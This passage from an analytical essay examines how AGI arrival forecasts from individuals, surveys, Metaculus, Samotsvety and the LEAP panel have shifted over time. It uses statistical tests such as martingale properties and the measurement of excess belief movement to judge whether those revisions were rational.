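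He then reversed direction, and by April 2026 his median was about a year and a half earlier. It moved slightly earlier again in August. In November, he and his co-authors gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, and the middle of that range implies a median at the end of 2027. If that was roughly his own median, it had moved almost three years earlier in about ten months, a drift of around −3.5, and had nearly returned to where it was in January 2025.

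The interval between forecasts matters as much as the direction of the change. From November 2020 to January 2026, the predicted date moved only from 2030 to December 2030. That drift of 0.1 is almost a perfect countdown, but it leaves out a move of three years earlier and another of three years later. A very short interval can instead exaggerate a change. A shift of a year and a half earlier in under three months gives a drift of −7, which looks alarming, though the shift in the other direction the year before was larger.

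Eli Lifland started with a much later forecast. His median was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025, which gives drifts of about −10, −8 and −6 years per year over the three intervals. By January 2026 his median had moved later, to January 2035, a drift of +4.5 years per year over nine months. In April 2026 he moved it about a year and a half earlier, as Kokotajlo had.

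He is unusually frank about his reasons. In 2021 he was discounting short timelines because he thought people who work on AI safety were self-selected for expecting AGI early. He changed his mind in 2022, after he and other forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on two benchmarks. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was at least partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines.

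Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts are harder to treat as independent evidence because the two men have influenced each other. In August 2021 their medians were 31 years apart, 2029 for Kokotajlo and 2060 for Lifland. By April 2025 they were three years apart, 2028 and 2031, almost entirely because Lifland had changed his. Lifland also influenced Kokotajlo, who gave an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic as his main reason for moving from 2027 to 2028. When both moved their forecasts to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026, they were reading the same evidence, using the same model and talking to each other.

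### Other repeat forecasters, 2023 to 2026

In April 2026, a forecaster who had noticed these reversals made a wider comparison, charting everyone they could find who had done the same. Each person needed at least two forecasts with specific dates, some statement of uncertainty, and a definition of AGI close to "most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". The forecaster wanted to follow the same people over time because a group's average can change when different people join, even if nobody in it has changed their mind.

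In 2023 and 2024, most forecasts on the chart moved earlier. Over 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved their dates later, and Benjamin Todd was the only individual who moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier, including the person who drew the chart.

The chart is good evidence of which way forecasts moved but poor evidence of how far. Its author sorted the forecasts into four periods (2023 or before, early 2025, late 2025, April 2026), so forecasts from August and December 2025 appear together, and readers can't reliably calculate drift from it. The uncertainty ranges are partly guesses, because forecasters had stated their uncertainty in different ways. The definitions are also only roughly alike, since some people forecast a superhuman coder and others the automation of 99% of remote work, and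 some changed definitions between their own forecasts. The unanimity of early 2026 doesn't amount to many independent judgements, because these people follow the same benchmarks and read each other's posts.

### "Twenty years away" since the 1950s

Long before any of these series began, people joked that AI is always twenty years away. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested whether this was true using 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the year to which a forecaster had given 50%, the midpoint of a range, or the median expert's year if the source was a group. If someone had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that year unchanged.

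The predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied most often put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 they classed as expert, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 others. Fifteen predictions had already failed, most of them made before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s, and the times these had allowed for AI to arrive were spread similarly. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the idea that people expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

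The 95 predictions mostly come from different people, who could honestly produce a cluster at twenty years without anyone moving a date. Suppose one researcher says in 1970 that AI will arrive in 1990, a second says in 1990 that it will arrive in 2010, and a third says in 2010 that it will arrive in 2030. If each keeps to their date, the pooled record still shows "twenty years" every time, with a drift of 1. Another explanation for the cluster is that twenty years is a comfortable distance, soon enough for the work to seem relevant but too far away for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong before retirement. That would be a serious charge against a single person who kept predicting twenty years.

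The pooled record shows that two of these three were wrong, which is a reason to be suspicious of the third. But the third may not be using the same faulty reasoning, and may have evidence that nobody had in 1970. One person who said "twenty years" on all three occasions would be in a worse position. They would have moved their own date by forty years, after twice giving AI a 50% chance of arriving within a period and seeing it fail to arrive. By their own forecast, the chance of it failing to arrive both times was one in four. They could say that they had always believed in a constant hazard rate, but they would then have to explain why forty years of research had brought AI no closer.

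Published predictions can also cluster around twenty years because of who chooses to publish. People who expect AI within a few decades write about it, while those who expect it in three centuries mostly write about other things. If each generation produces a few dozen people who think AI is near enough to be interesting, the predicted wait in published forecasts will stay around twenty years, regardless of progress in AI research.

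Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts, turned out to rest on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was reached, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". It appeared 62 times, exactly the number of supposed experts. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, were in both groups, since they had cited reasons on one occasion and relied on their own authority on another. Sotala and Armstrong accepted the correction, and Armstrong divided the predictions again by who had made them:

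| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers expect AI much sooner than other AI researchers do, which fits the idea that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Armstrong still found that every group except "everyone else" favoured 10 to 25 years, though he warned that the data were very sparse. The joke therefore has some truth as a description of forecasters as a group, but Kurzweil, who appears in the collection more than once, is a clear exception.

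### Changed definitions and selective memory

Even one person's forecasts can show a false drift if the milestone changes between them. In November 2020, Kokotajlo forecast 2030 for the "point of no return", after which people could no longer change how things turn out. His November 2023 forecast was for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs, and his January 2026 forecast was for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. AI Futures puts all of them on one graph as AGI, which is defensible but inexact. Mowshowitz notes that people use "timelines" to mean the arrival of an AI with particular abilities, its effects on the physical world, the point of no return, or a visible takeover by AI.

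The assumptions behind a forecast can also change. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues announced that their future forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. They had not been clear about this before, and some of them had assumed the opposite of what the group's documents implied. A forecaster who stops allowing for government intervention will name an earlier date even if their view of AI has not changed.

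Journalists can report a change that no forecaster made. Newspapers did this when they compared the most likely year in *AI 2027* with later medians. When the scenario came out, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would be annoying. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note about the difference to *AI 2027* that November, but the articles still made the comparison. Some also attributed the date on the group's website to Kokotajlo, though it came from Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median did move later, by about two and a half years since the scenario appeared.

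People are also selective about which forecasts they remember. AI Forecast Ledger records what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four included predictions by Musk and by Amodei, and the claim that hospitals could stop training radiologists. Loud predictions tend to be bold and have short deadlines, so a list of them will contain many misses even if the same people's quieter forecasts were accurate.

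Some forecasters change their timelines without having published an earlier estimate. The person who asked *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines?* had the impression that almost nobody ever did. Several people replied that they had. One had never published an estimate, but said he had moved his date later because of slow progress on self-driving cars, having expected in 2018 that full self-driving would arrive by 2023. Another contributor did have a record of his estimates. In 2015 he roughly expected AGI in ten years, and by 2022 his median was around 2030, a drift of 0.7 years per year. He calculated that if his revisions kept shrinking by half, his median would be mid-2032 in 2029 and late 2033 in 2032.

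## Surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms over time

A person who gives a new date for the same milestone has either changed their mind or accounted for the time that has passed. A group's date can also change because different people answered, even if no individual's view has changed.

Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters who work through questions together, asked eight people for the year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance. The answers ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. If the person who said 2060 had missed the next round and the other seven had repeated their answers, the average would have dropped to 2039. If the person who said 2050 had missed it too, the average would have dropped to 2037, even though none of the remaining six had changed their answer. The median, 2038, would have moved by only one year, which is a good reason to use medians for small groups.

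### Fresh samples, drop-outs and changed questions

A repeated cross-section surveys a fresh sample of people each time, while a panel surveys the same people again. Fresh samples can differ in unplanned ways. In 2016, researchers educated in Asia gave a forecast of 30 years, and those educated in North America gave 74. If a quarter of a survey's respondents came from the first group and the rest from the second, a simple average would be 63 years. With half from each, it would be 52. A change in who publishes at AI conferences could therefore shorten the average forecast by eleven years, even if neither group's forecast changed.

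A panel surveys the same people each time, which avoids comparing different respondents, but some of them drop out. People who think AGI is a century off may get tired of answering questions about it, and if they leave, the panel's average forecast will move earlier even if nobody has changed their mind. Comparing only people who answered both times removes this effect, but leaves a smaller group that may be unusually interested in the subject.

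Changes in the questions also make surveys hard to compare over time. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016; short version published in 2014) reported that experts gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. A 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers produced a median of 2061. The two surveys asked different people about differently worded milestones, so the gap of ten or twenty years between their dates doesn't show that experts quickly became more pessimistic.

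The same survey answers can give different dates, depending on how the analyst combines them. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses a 2023 survey. Taking the median of the respondents' probability curves instead of their average changed the combined forecast a lot, though the analyst had very low confidence that this was an improvement. Fitting more flexible curves to each person's answers barely changed it. A survey team that switched from averages to medians between two waves could report a large shift in expert opinion that came entirely from the change in method.

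### Machine-learning researchers, 2016 to 2024

The longest series of this kind is AI Impacts' survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption by companies, and to assume that no disaster interrupts science.

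Half of the respondents name the years by which they think high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half give the probability that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves, and takes the date at which the average reaches 50% as the group's forecast.

A separate question asks about the full automation of labour, so the table keeps the two apart.

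| Survey | Respondents | HLMI: median date | HLMI: median wait | Full automation: median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |

The wait for HLMI shrank between 2016 and 2022 almost entirely because six years went by. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported a preliminary median of 2059 and described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016. The wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but the predicted date had moved only two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059. The final median was 2060, just one year earlier than in 2016. That is a drift of about −0.2 years per calendar year, close to the zero drift of a pure countdown.

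Over the next fourteen months, by contrast, the date moved thirteen years earlier, a drift of about −11. Some of that could be a composition effect, because the organisers had widened the sample from two publication venues to six (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In the published version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely to respond than others. But ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and forecasters on Metaculus moved their dates much earlier at around the same time. News about AI probably explains most of the shift, but nobody can say exactly how much, because the survey did not follow the same people.

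*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that again questioned some people who had answered in 2016. Their combined median for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, a change the paper treats as statistically insignificant because the group was small. The 2019 respondents as a whole, however, expected many narrower milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. Someone can consistently expect HLMI later and these milestones sooner if they think the last steps to HLMI are the hard ones.

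### Two questions that should have one answer

The full-automation column is harder to believe. The first survey asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, calls this question logically similar to the one about HLMI, with more emphasis on employment. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation can't come after HLMI. Yet the 2016 median for full automation was 77 years later than the one for HLMI, and the gap in 2023 was almost as wide.

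Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the need to deploy the machines, but the survey asks when machines *could* do the work. A likelier explanation is that people picture different things. "Every task" may bring to mind a list of puzzles and skills, while "every occupation" brings to mind surgeons, plumbers and judges.

Between 2016 and 2022, the median for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the median for full automation moved 26 years later, a drift of about 4. In the following fourteen months, the full automation median moved 48 years earlier, a drift of about −41. As with Kokotajlo's early forecasts, a small change in probability can move such a distant median by decades, so these shifts are weak evidence of how much anyone's views changed.

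The newest report, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, covers the survey of late 2024. Its subtitle summarises the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Respondents answered before most forecasters moved to later dates in 2025 and then to earlier ones in 2026, so the survey reflects neither change.

Delays like this are normal for surveys. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed the 2024 results as coming soon. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues cited 2047 as the median in the most recent large survey, which researchers had answered in October 2023. A reader who added the survey's 24-year wait to 2026 would get 2050, three years later than the median the respondents gave.

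### LEAP, a panel that answers again

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate). In mid-2025 it asked them how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which rates technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10.

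The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages:

| Group | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

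The rise is small, but time alone should have pushed the averages slightly down. Nine months had passed, so AI had less time left to transform society by the question's fixed date of 2040. The panelists must have learned something that outweighed this effect.

Because LEAP is a panel that questions the same people repeatedly, it also shows how individuals' answers changed. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% became more impressed by AI by more than a point and 11% became less impressed by more than a point. A survey that drew a new sample each time would have shown only the small rise in the average.

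Despite the post's title, the repeated question was about impact and involved no dates. Someone could raise their answer without expecting AGI any sooner if they decided that weaker AI would matter more than they had thought.

The 2026 survey also asked about AGI, defined as a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047. The institute was asking these questions for the first time, so there are no earlier forecasts to compare with these.

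The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree this century, and so leaves out the 20% chance that it won't. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Interpolating halfway between the experts' 50th and 75th percentiles puts that at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different people, but a date nearer 2057 than 2050 is more comparable with an ordinary median date from outside LEAP.

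The question is also about what the panel will agree on, and a majority might take years to recognise an AGI that already exists. An earlier LEAP question caused more confusion. Experts estimated what share of panelists would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030, and their average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario, but an expert could think the scenario impossible and still expect 23% of colleagues to pick it. The institute corrected its report after a reader known as titotal objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

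The gap between LEAP and the most aggressive forecasters seems to reflect a disagreement about AI itself, since definitions don't explain it. The middle of Lifland and Kokotajlo's November 2026 range for Top-Expert-Dominating AI implies a median at the end of 2027. LEAP's milestone requires less skill, yet its median expert's date was more than twenty years later. The cost limit, the vote, and Lifland and Kokotajlo's assumption of no deliberate slowdown could explain some of the gap, and the six months between the forecasts could explain more.

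### Metaculus and its two AGI questions

Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who takes part, and participants can change theirs at any time. This gives a nearly continuous record, but the group of forecasters keeps changing. Its question about "weakly general" AI had about 20 forecasters in early 2020, 747 by mid-2023 and around 1,800 by 2026, so some of the early movement in the combined forecast must come from new arrivals. Forecasters who stop visiting may also leave behind forecasts they no longer hold.

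The weaker question requires one system that can do what a typical college graduate does easily. Among other things, it must answer the mathematics questions on the SAT, an American college admission test, from images, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the median forecast in early 2020 as 2050. By mid-2022 it was October 2042, and by July 2023 it was January 2026.

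In mid-2023, the median forecast on Metaculus was January 2026. That month passed with the question still open, and by mid-2026 the median was 3 September 2027. The median date had moved twenty months later in three years, a drift of about 0.6 years per year, while the forecast wait had fallen from two and a half years to just over one.

This delay is hard to interpret because the question's wording requires that someone has "devised, tested, and publicly announced" the system, so an AI that could pass every test doesn't count until somebody runs the tests. AI companies have little reason to check whether their best model can finish a 1984 video game. Statements such as Brockman's or Huang's don't settle the question either. Part of the twenty months may therefore be the time forecasters expect testing and announcement to take, but nobody can separate that from doubts about the technology.

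The mid-2026 forecast also gave a 25% chance of a qualifying system before 23 September 2026. If none appeared by then, the new median would be the old 62.5th percentile. The old 75th percentile was November 2029, so if probability was spread evenly between the old median and that date, the new median would be around October 2028. A few months passing would by itself have delayed the median by a year, because the forecasters had thought early success quite likely.

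The stronger question adds a two-hour Turing test with images and sound as well as text, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine. The system also needs expert knowledge in many fields and enough robotic skill to assemble a model car from instructions. An AI that did every remote job would not meet these criteria if it couldn't assemble the car. A forecaster who expects software to advance faster than robots should therefore give this question a later date than AI Futures' milestones, which concern only cognitive work.

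According to The Decoder, the median for this question moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in the year to July 2023. It was July 2031 at the start of 2025 and November 2033 a year later. 80,000 Hours attributes the later date mainly to disappointment with reasoning models. Developers had trained these models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. People had hoped the skill would carry over to messier jobs such as booking a flight or organising an event, but it mostly didn't. The presenter said he wasn't very confident in this explanation.

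The milestone's failure to arrive in 2025 could account for only a small part of the delay. If forecasters had given that year a 5% chance, ruling it out would move the median to the old 52.5th percentile. In the mid-2026 forecast, the median and the 75th percentile were about six years apart. If the older forecast was about as wide, those 2.5 percentage points would cover about seven months. The other year and three-quarters would have come from news or from forecasters joining or leaving.

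By mid-2026 the median was 8 November 2030, three years earlier than in January. Individual forecasters also reversed direction in those months. Someone who checked the platform only in January 2025 and July 2026 would have seen the date move by eight months and missed both swings. A survey held every year or two would miss such swings too.

### Samotsvety's change of method

Samotsvety's forecasts are useful because almost the same people made them twice, a few months apart. The group defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts. It asked its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition rather than its letter.

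In late 2022 Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance within twenty years and a 73% chance by 2100. In January 2023 the group's average forecast was 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Interpolating between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives about 50% by 2042, some 18 percentage points higher than the earlier forecast for the same period. Samotsvety nevertheless described the older figures as only "a bit lower". The older forecast didn't include a median date, but its median must have been later than 2042, so the median moved earlier by an unknown amount.

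The forecasters had spent more time with new AI systems and had seen Microsoft negotiating to invest billions more in OpenAI. As a group, they had also come to rely more on thinking through AI progress year by year, including the chance of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan, though some still gave weight to Laplace's rule and semi-informative priors. According to the arguments about measured progress, that change in method can move a forecaster's date much earlier even if nothing new has happened in the world.

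Samotsvety warned that its members' good track record came mostly from questions that close within a year, and that the members most interested in AI may have chosen to take part. Its forecast isn't fully independent of the individual records, since Eli Lifland contributed to it.

### Drift by source and period

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, platforms and models all show it. This agreement makes it unlikely that changes in who was asked explain the whole shift, since a change in conference attendance wouldn't affect Metaculus. It is weaker evidence that the new dates are right, because all these groups were reacting to the same AI models and headlines.

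Short intervals exaggerate some of the drifts in the table below, as they did for Kokotajlo.

| Source and milestone | Period | Change in median date | Drift | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2016 to 2022 | 2061 to 2060 | −0.2 | No |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2022 to 2023 | 2060 to 2047 | −11 | No |
| AI Impacts, full automation | 2016 to 2022 | 2138 to 2164 | 4 | No |
| AI Impacts, full automation | 2022 to 2023 | 2164 to 2116 | −41 | No |
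| 2016 respondents asked again, HLMI | 2016 to 2019 | 2062 to 2076 | 4 | Yes, but few |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | early 2020 to July 2023 | 2050 to January 2026 | −7 | Partly |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2023 to mid-2026 | January 2026 to September 2027 | 0.6 | Partly |
| Metaculus, general AI | mid-2022 to July 2023 | mid-2057 to October 2031 | −26 | Partly |
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2023 to January 2025 | October 2031 to July 2031 | −0.2 | Partly |
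| Metaculus, general AI | January 2025 to January 2026 | July 2031 to November 2033 | 2.3 | Partly |
| Metaculus, general AI | January to mid-2026 | November 2033 to November 2030 | −6 | Partly |
| Samotsvety, AGI | late 2022 to January 2023 | after 2042 to 2041 | Negative, size unknown | Nearly all |
| LEAP experts, AGI | April–May 2026 only | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | None yet | Panel |

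## What a run of revisions reveals about a forecaster

Kokotajlo's median date moved earlier until 2022, later throughout 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The Metaculus date for general AI also moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Nobody can score those dates until the milestone arrives, but a sequence of forecasts can look suspect long before that. Someone who gives the same event a 30% chance, then 60%, then 30%, then 60%, with little news in between, is making a mistake whether or not the event happens.

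### What a rational forecaster can't foresee

Suppose a forecaster today gives a 40% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036 but expects, on average, to give 50% next year. They already have grounds for saying 50%. A rational forecaster's probability for a fixed event today therefore equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by the chance of each. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

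A rational forecaster can predict the direction of their next change in confidence, but the average change they expect must be zero. People often wrongly shorten this to "you can't predict which way you'll change your mind". Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that Trump won an election and is about to open the newspaper that will settle it. This person can be 99% sure that their confidence will rise, but it would rise by only one point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the average change is zero.

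A forecaster with a constant hazard rate and a ten-year median gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the next ten years. There is a 93% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in the first year, in which case the chance of it arriving by the original date falls to 46%. There is a 7% chance that it does arrive, which raises the probability to 100%. The forecaster can therefore be 93% sure of becoming slightly more doubtful that AGI will arrive by that date, without having any reason to be more doubtful now.

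The same rule applies to the mean date, which is 14.4 years away in this forecast. If the year passes without AGI, the mean date moves one year later, and if AGI arrives, it moves about 14 years earlier, to the day of arrival. Weighted by their probabilities, 93% and 7%, the two moves cancel.

This rule doesn't hold for the median date. An uneventful year also moves the median one year later, but arrival moves it only about nine and a half years earlier, because the median was closer than the mean. On average, the median moves about 0.3 years later. A forecaster who quotes medians should therefore expect to postpone the date on average, even if every forecast is perfect.

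In practice the slippage looks worse than that, because the one big move to an earlier date happens on the day AGI arrives, and after that day nobody is forecasting it. Anyone still publishing AGI timelines because they think it hasn't arrived has seen only the small delays. As long as AGI hasn't arrived, this forecaster's mean and median dates both move a full year later every year. Even a perfect forecaster's record would show slow slippage, so only slippage beyond what non-arrival explains is evidence of poor forecasting.

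### "It is always ten years away"

Critics have long accused AI forecasters of never changing their answer. Suppose someone always says "ten years" and is right, meaning that the hazard rate is constant and gives a ten-year median. The table shows how likely this person is to still be waiting, and how likely the same wait would be if the true median were 100 years.

| Years of saying "ten years" | Chance of no arrival if the median is 10 years | Chance if the median is really 100 years |
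|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 93% |
| 20 | 25% | 87% |
| 30 | 12.5% | 81% |
| 50 | 3% | 71% |

If a forecaster has kept saying "ten years" for a decade and AI hasn't arrived, that is only weak evidence of a mistake, since a correct forecaster has an even chance of being in this position. After thirty years, the record is 6.5 times as likely if the true median was a century as if it was ten years, which should worry the forecaster but could still be bad luck. The chance of a correct forecaster having such a record falls below 5% after 43 years. In general, this takes a little over four times the wait the forecaster keeps quoting, so "next year" becomes untenable in about four years and "twenty years" only after 86.

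People also choose the target of the joke in hindsight. If sixteen technologies each had a true, constant ten-year median, about two would still not exist after thirty years, and people would joke about those two.

The charge applies much sooner to a forecaster who claims to measure progress. The forecaster with the rising hazard rate, who started at ten years, should say about six more after five uneventful years. To say ten again, they need bad news that adds nearly four years to their estimate, and to say it a third time, they need as much again. Two such disappointments in a decade could be chance, but after three or four, it is more likely that they are measuring the remaining distance wrongly.

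The best-known joke of this kind is that fusion power is always decades away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, checked it against 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. They estimated that scientists put fusion 19.3 years away in about 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023, which implies arrival dates of 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. In the first decade the date slipped by 19 years, a drift of 1.9, so the wait grew by nine years. In the second it slipped by nearly ten years, a drift of 0.95, so the wait barely changed. In the third the date stayed at 2041, a drift of zero, so the wait shrank by ten years.

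So the predicted wait for fusion was not always the same, though this record doesn't reflect well on the forecasters either. The evidence is also weak, because Takeda and colleagues counted papers that only repeat the joke as estimates of thirty or fifty years, and the shrinking wait in their straight-line fits isn't statistically significant. Takeda repeats the finding in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* (2026), where he also says he co-founded a fusion company.

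### Do revisions predict further revisions?

Economists test a run of forecasts for the same event by checking whether successive revisions are correlated. They should be uncorrelated, because if a forecaster's increase in March made another increase likely in June, they could have made June's change in March.

In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) tested whether successive revisions were correlated in forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Fifty of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation, so a revision in one direction tended to be followed by another in the same direction. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had already examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly. The pattern fitted people who dislike large, rapid changes because these look inconsistent.

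AI forecasters have a motive to revise their timelines gradually. Someone who moves from 2045 to 2030 overnight will have to explain the change, whereas moving to 2040, then 2035, then 2030 seems measured. But if all the news came before the first step, the gradual path is worse, because the forecaster published two dates they had reason to disbelieve.

Kokotajlo's record shows runs of this kind. In AI Futures' reconstruction and his later forecasts, his median date changed about ten times: four moves earlier, then three later, then three earlier. The direction reversed only twice in nine opportunities. If each direction were a coin flip, two or fewer reversals would occur about 9% of the time. This is only weak evidence that he absorbed new information slowly, because AI Futures inferred his two earliest dates, and because non-arrival pushes a median later in every period, which makes runs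 of delays more likely than coin flips would.

### Too much movement

A forecaster can also fail by changing their mind too much. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show that a rational forecaster's expected movement equals their expected fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p, the probability the forecaster gives to an event. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. So a forecaster who keeps changing their mind should, on average, become more certain.

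The proof takes one line. If the probability changes by d, then

d² = (old uncertainty − new uncertainty) + d(1 − 2p)

Because d averages zero whatever p is today, the last term averages zero, so the other two must be equal on average. Once everyone knows the outcome, uncertainty is zero, so the expected movement over the whole life of a question equals the uncertainty at the start.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by some fixed date a 20% chance, then 40%, then 15%, then 35%.

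| Forecast | Change | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | | | 0.16 |
| 40% | +0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 15% | −0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1275 |
| 35% | +0.20 | 0.04 | 0.2275 |

The movement adds up to 0.1425, while uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.2275. The forecaster has changed their mind a great deal and is less sure than when they started. They should expect another 0.2275 of movement before the question closes, which would bring the total to 0.37, more than twice the 0.16 they should have expected at the start.

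That only suggests excess movement, because the equality holds for the average over all the ways events could have gone, and some rational forecasters get contradictory news. Carlsmith limits how often this can happen with the rule that a rational forecaster should never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will multiply by x. The rise from 20% to 40% had at most a 50% chance. The fall to 15% had at most a 71% chance, by the same rule applied to the probability that AGI doesn't arrive, and the rise to 35% had at most a 43% chance. Multiplying these limits shows that a rational forecaster would follow this path at most 15% of the time, which is unusual but not strong evidence of irrationality.

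Augenblick and Rabin derive a stricter threshold for a single sequence. It implies that a rational forecaster who starts at 20% would have a total movement above about 2.2 less than 5% of the time, whatever the news. Reaching 2.2 would take more than forty swings of the size in the table. They also show that no single sequence can have too little movement to be rational, because a long series of tiny steps is sometimes right.

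The test works much better on many sequences at once. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than the forecasters' gain in certainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so the habit seems to be a trait of the person. On a large sports betting market, Augenblick and Rabin found that movement and uncertainty reduction were almost equal once they removed very short-term price changes.

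Forecasters who publish only dates can't be tested for excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however wild, could be quite likely for some rational forecaster. Moving from 2030 to 2045 and back is alarming if the forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2050, but it might reflect a change of a few percentage points if they put a fifth of their probability after 2100. Kurzweil and Musk gave only single years, so their records can show missed deadlines or an unusual drift but not excess movement.

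### Forty years of errors in one direction

Repeated errors in one direction seem like better evidence of a bad forecaster than a few swings. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, found this pattern in professional quarterly forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US government debt from 1981 to 2019. On average, the forecasters overestimated the rate by 0.18 percentage points one quarter ahead and by 0.7 points four quarters ahead. After one forecast that was too high, the next tended to be too high as well. When they revised a forecast downwards, they usually didn't revise it far enough.

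These people followed the news for a living and could check their forecasts every quarter. Economists have traditionally concluded that such forecasters are irrational, but Farmer and colleagues suggest instead that nobody knew how interest rates behave over decades. They simulated a forecaster who updates perfectly from 1951 onwards, but who starts out thinking that rates are unlikely to drift far for long. That belief fit the history up to then, since the United States had spent most of it on a gold or silver standard. The simulated forecaster reproduced all the main errors. In other simulations, forecasters were still far from the truth after seventy years of learning, because quarterly ups and downs provide little information about the long run.

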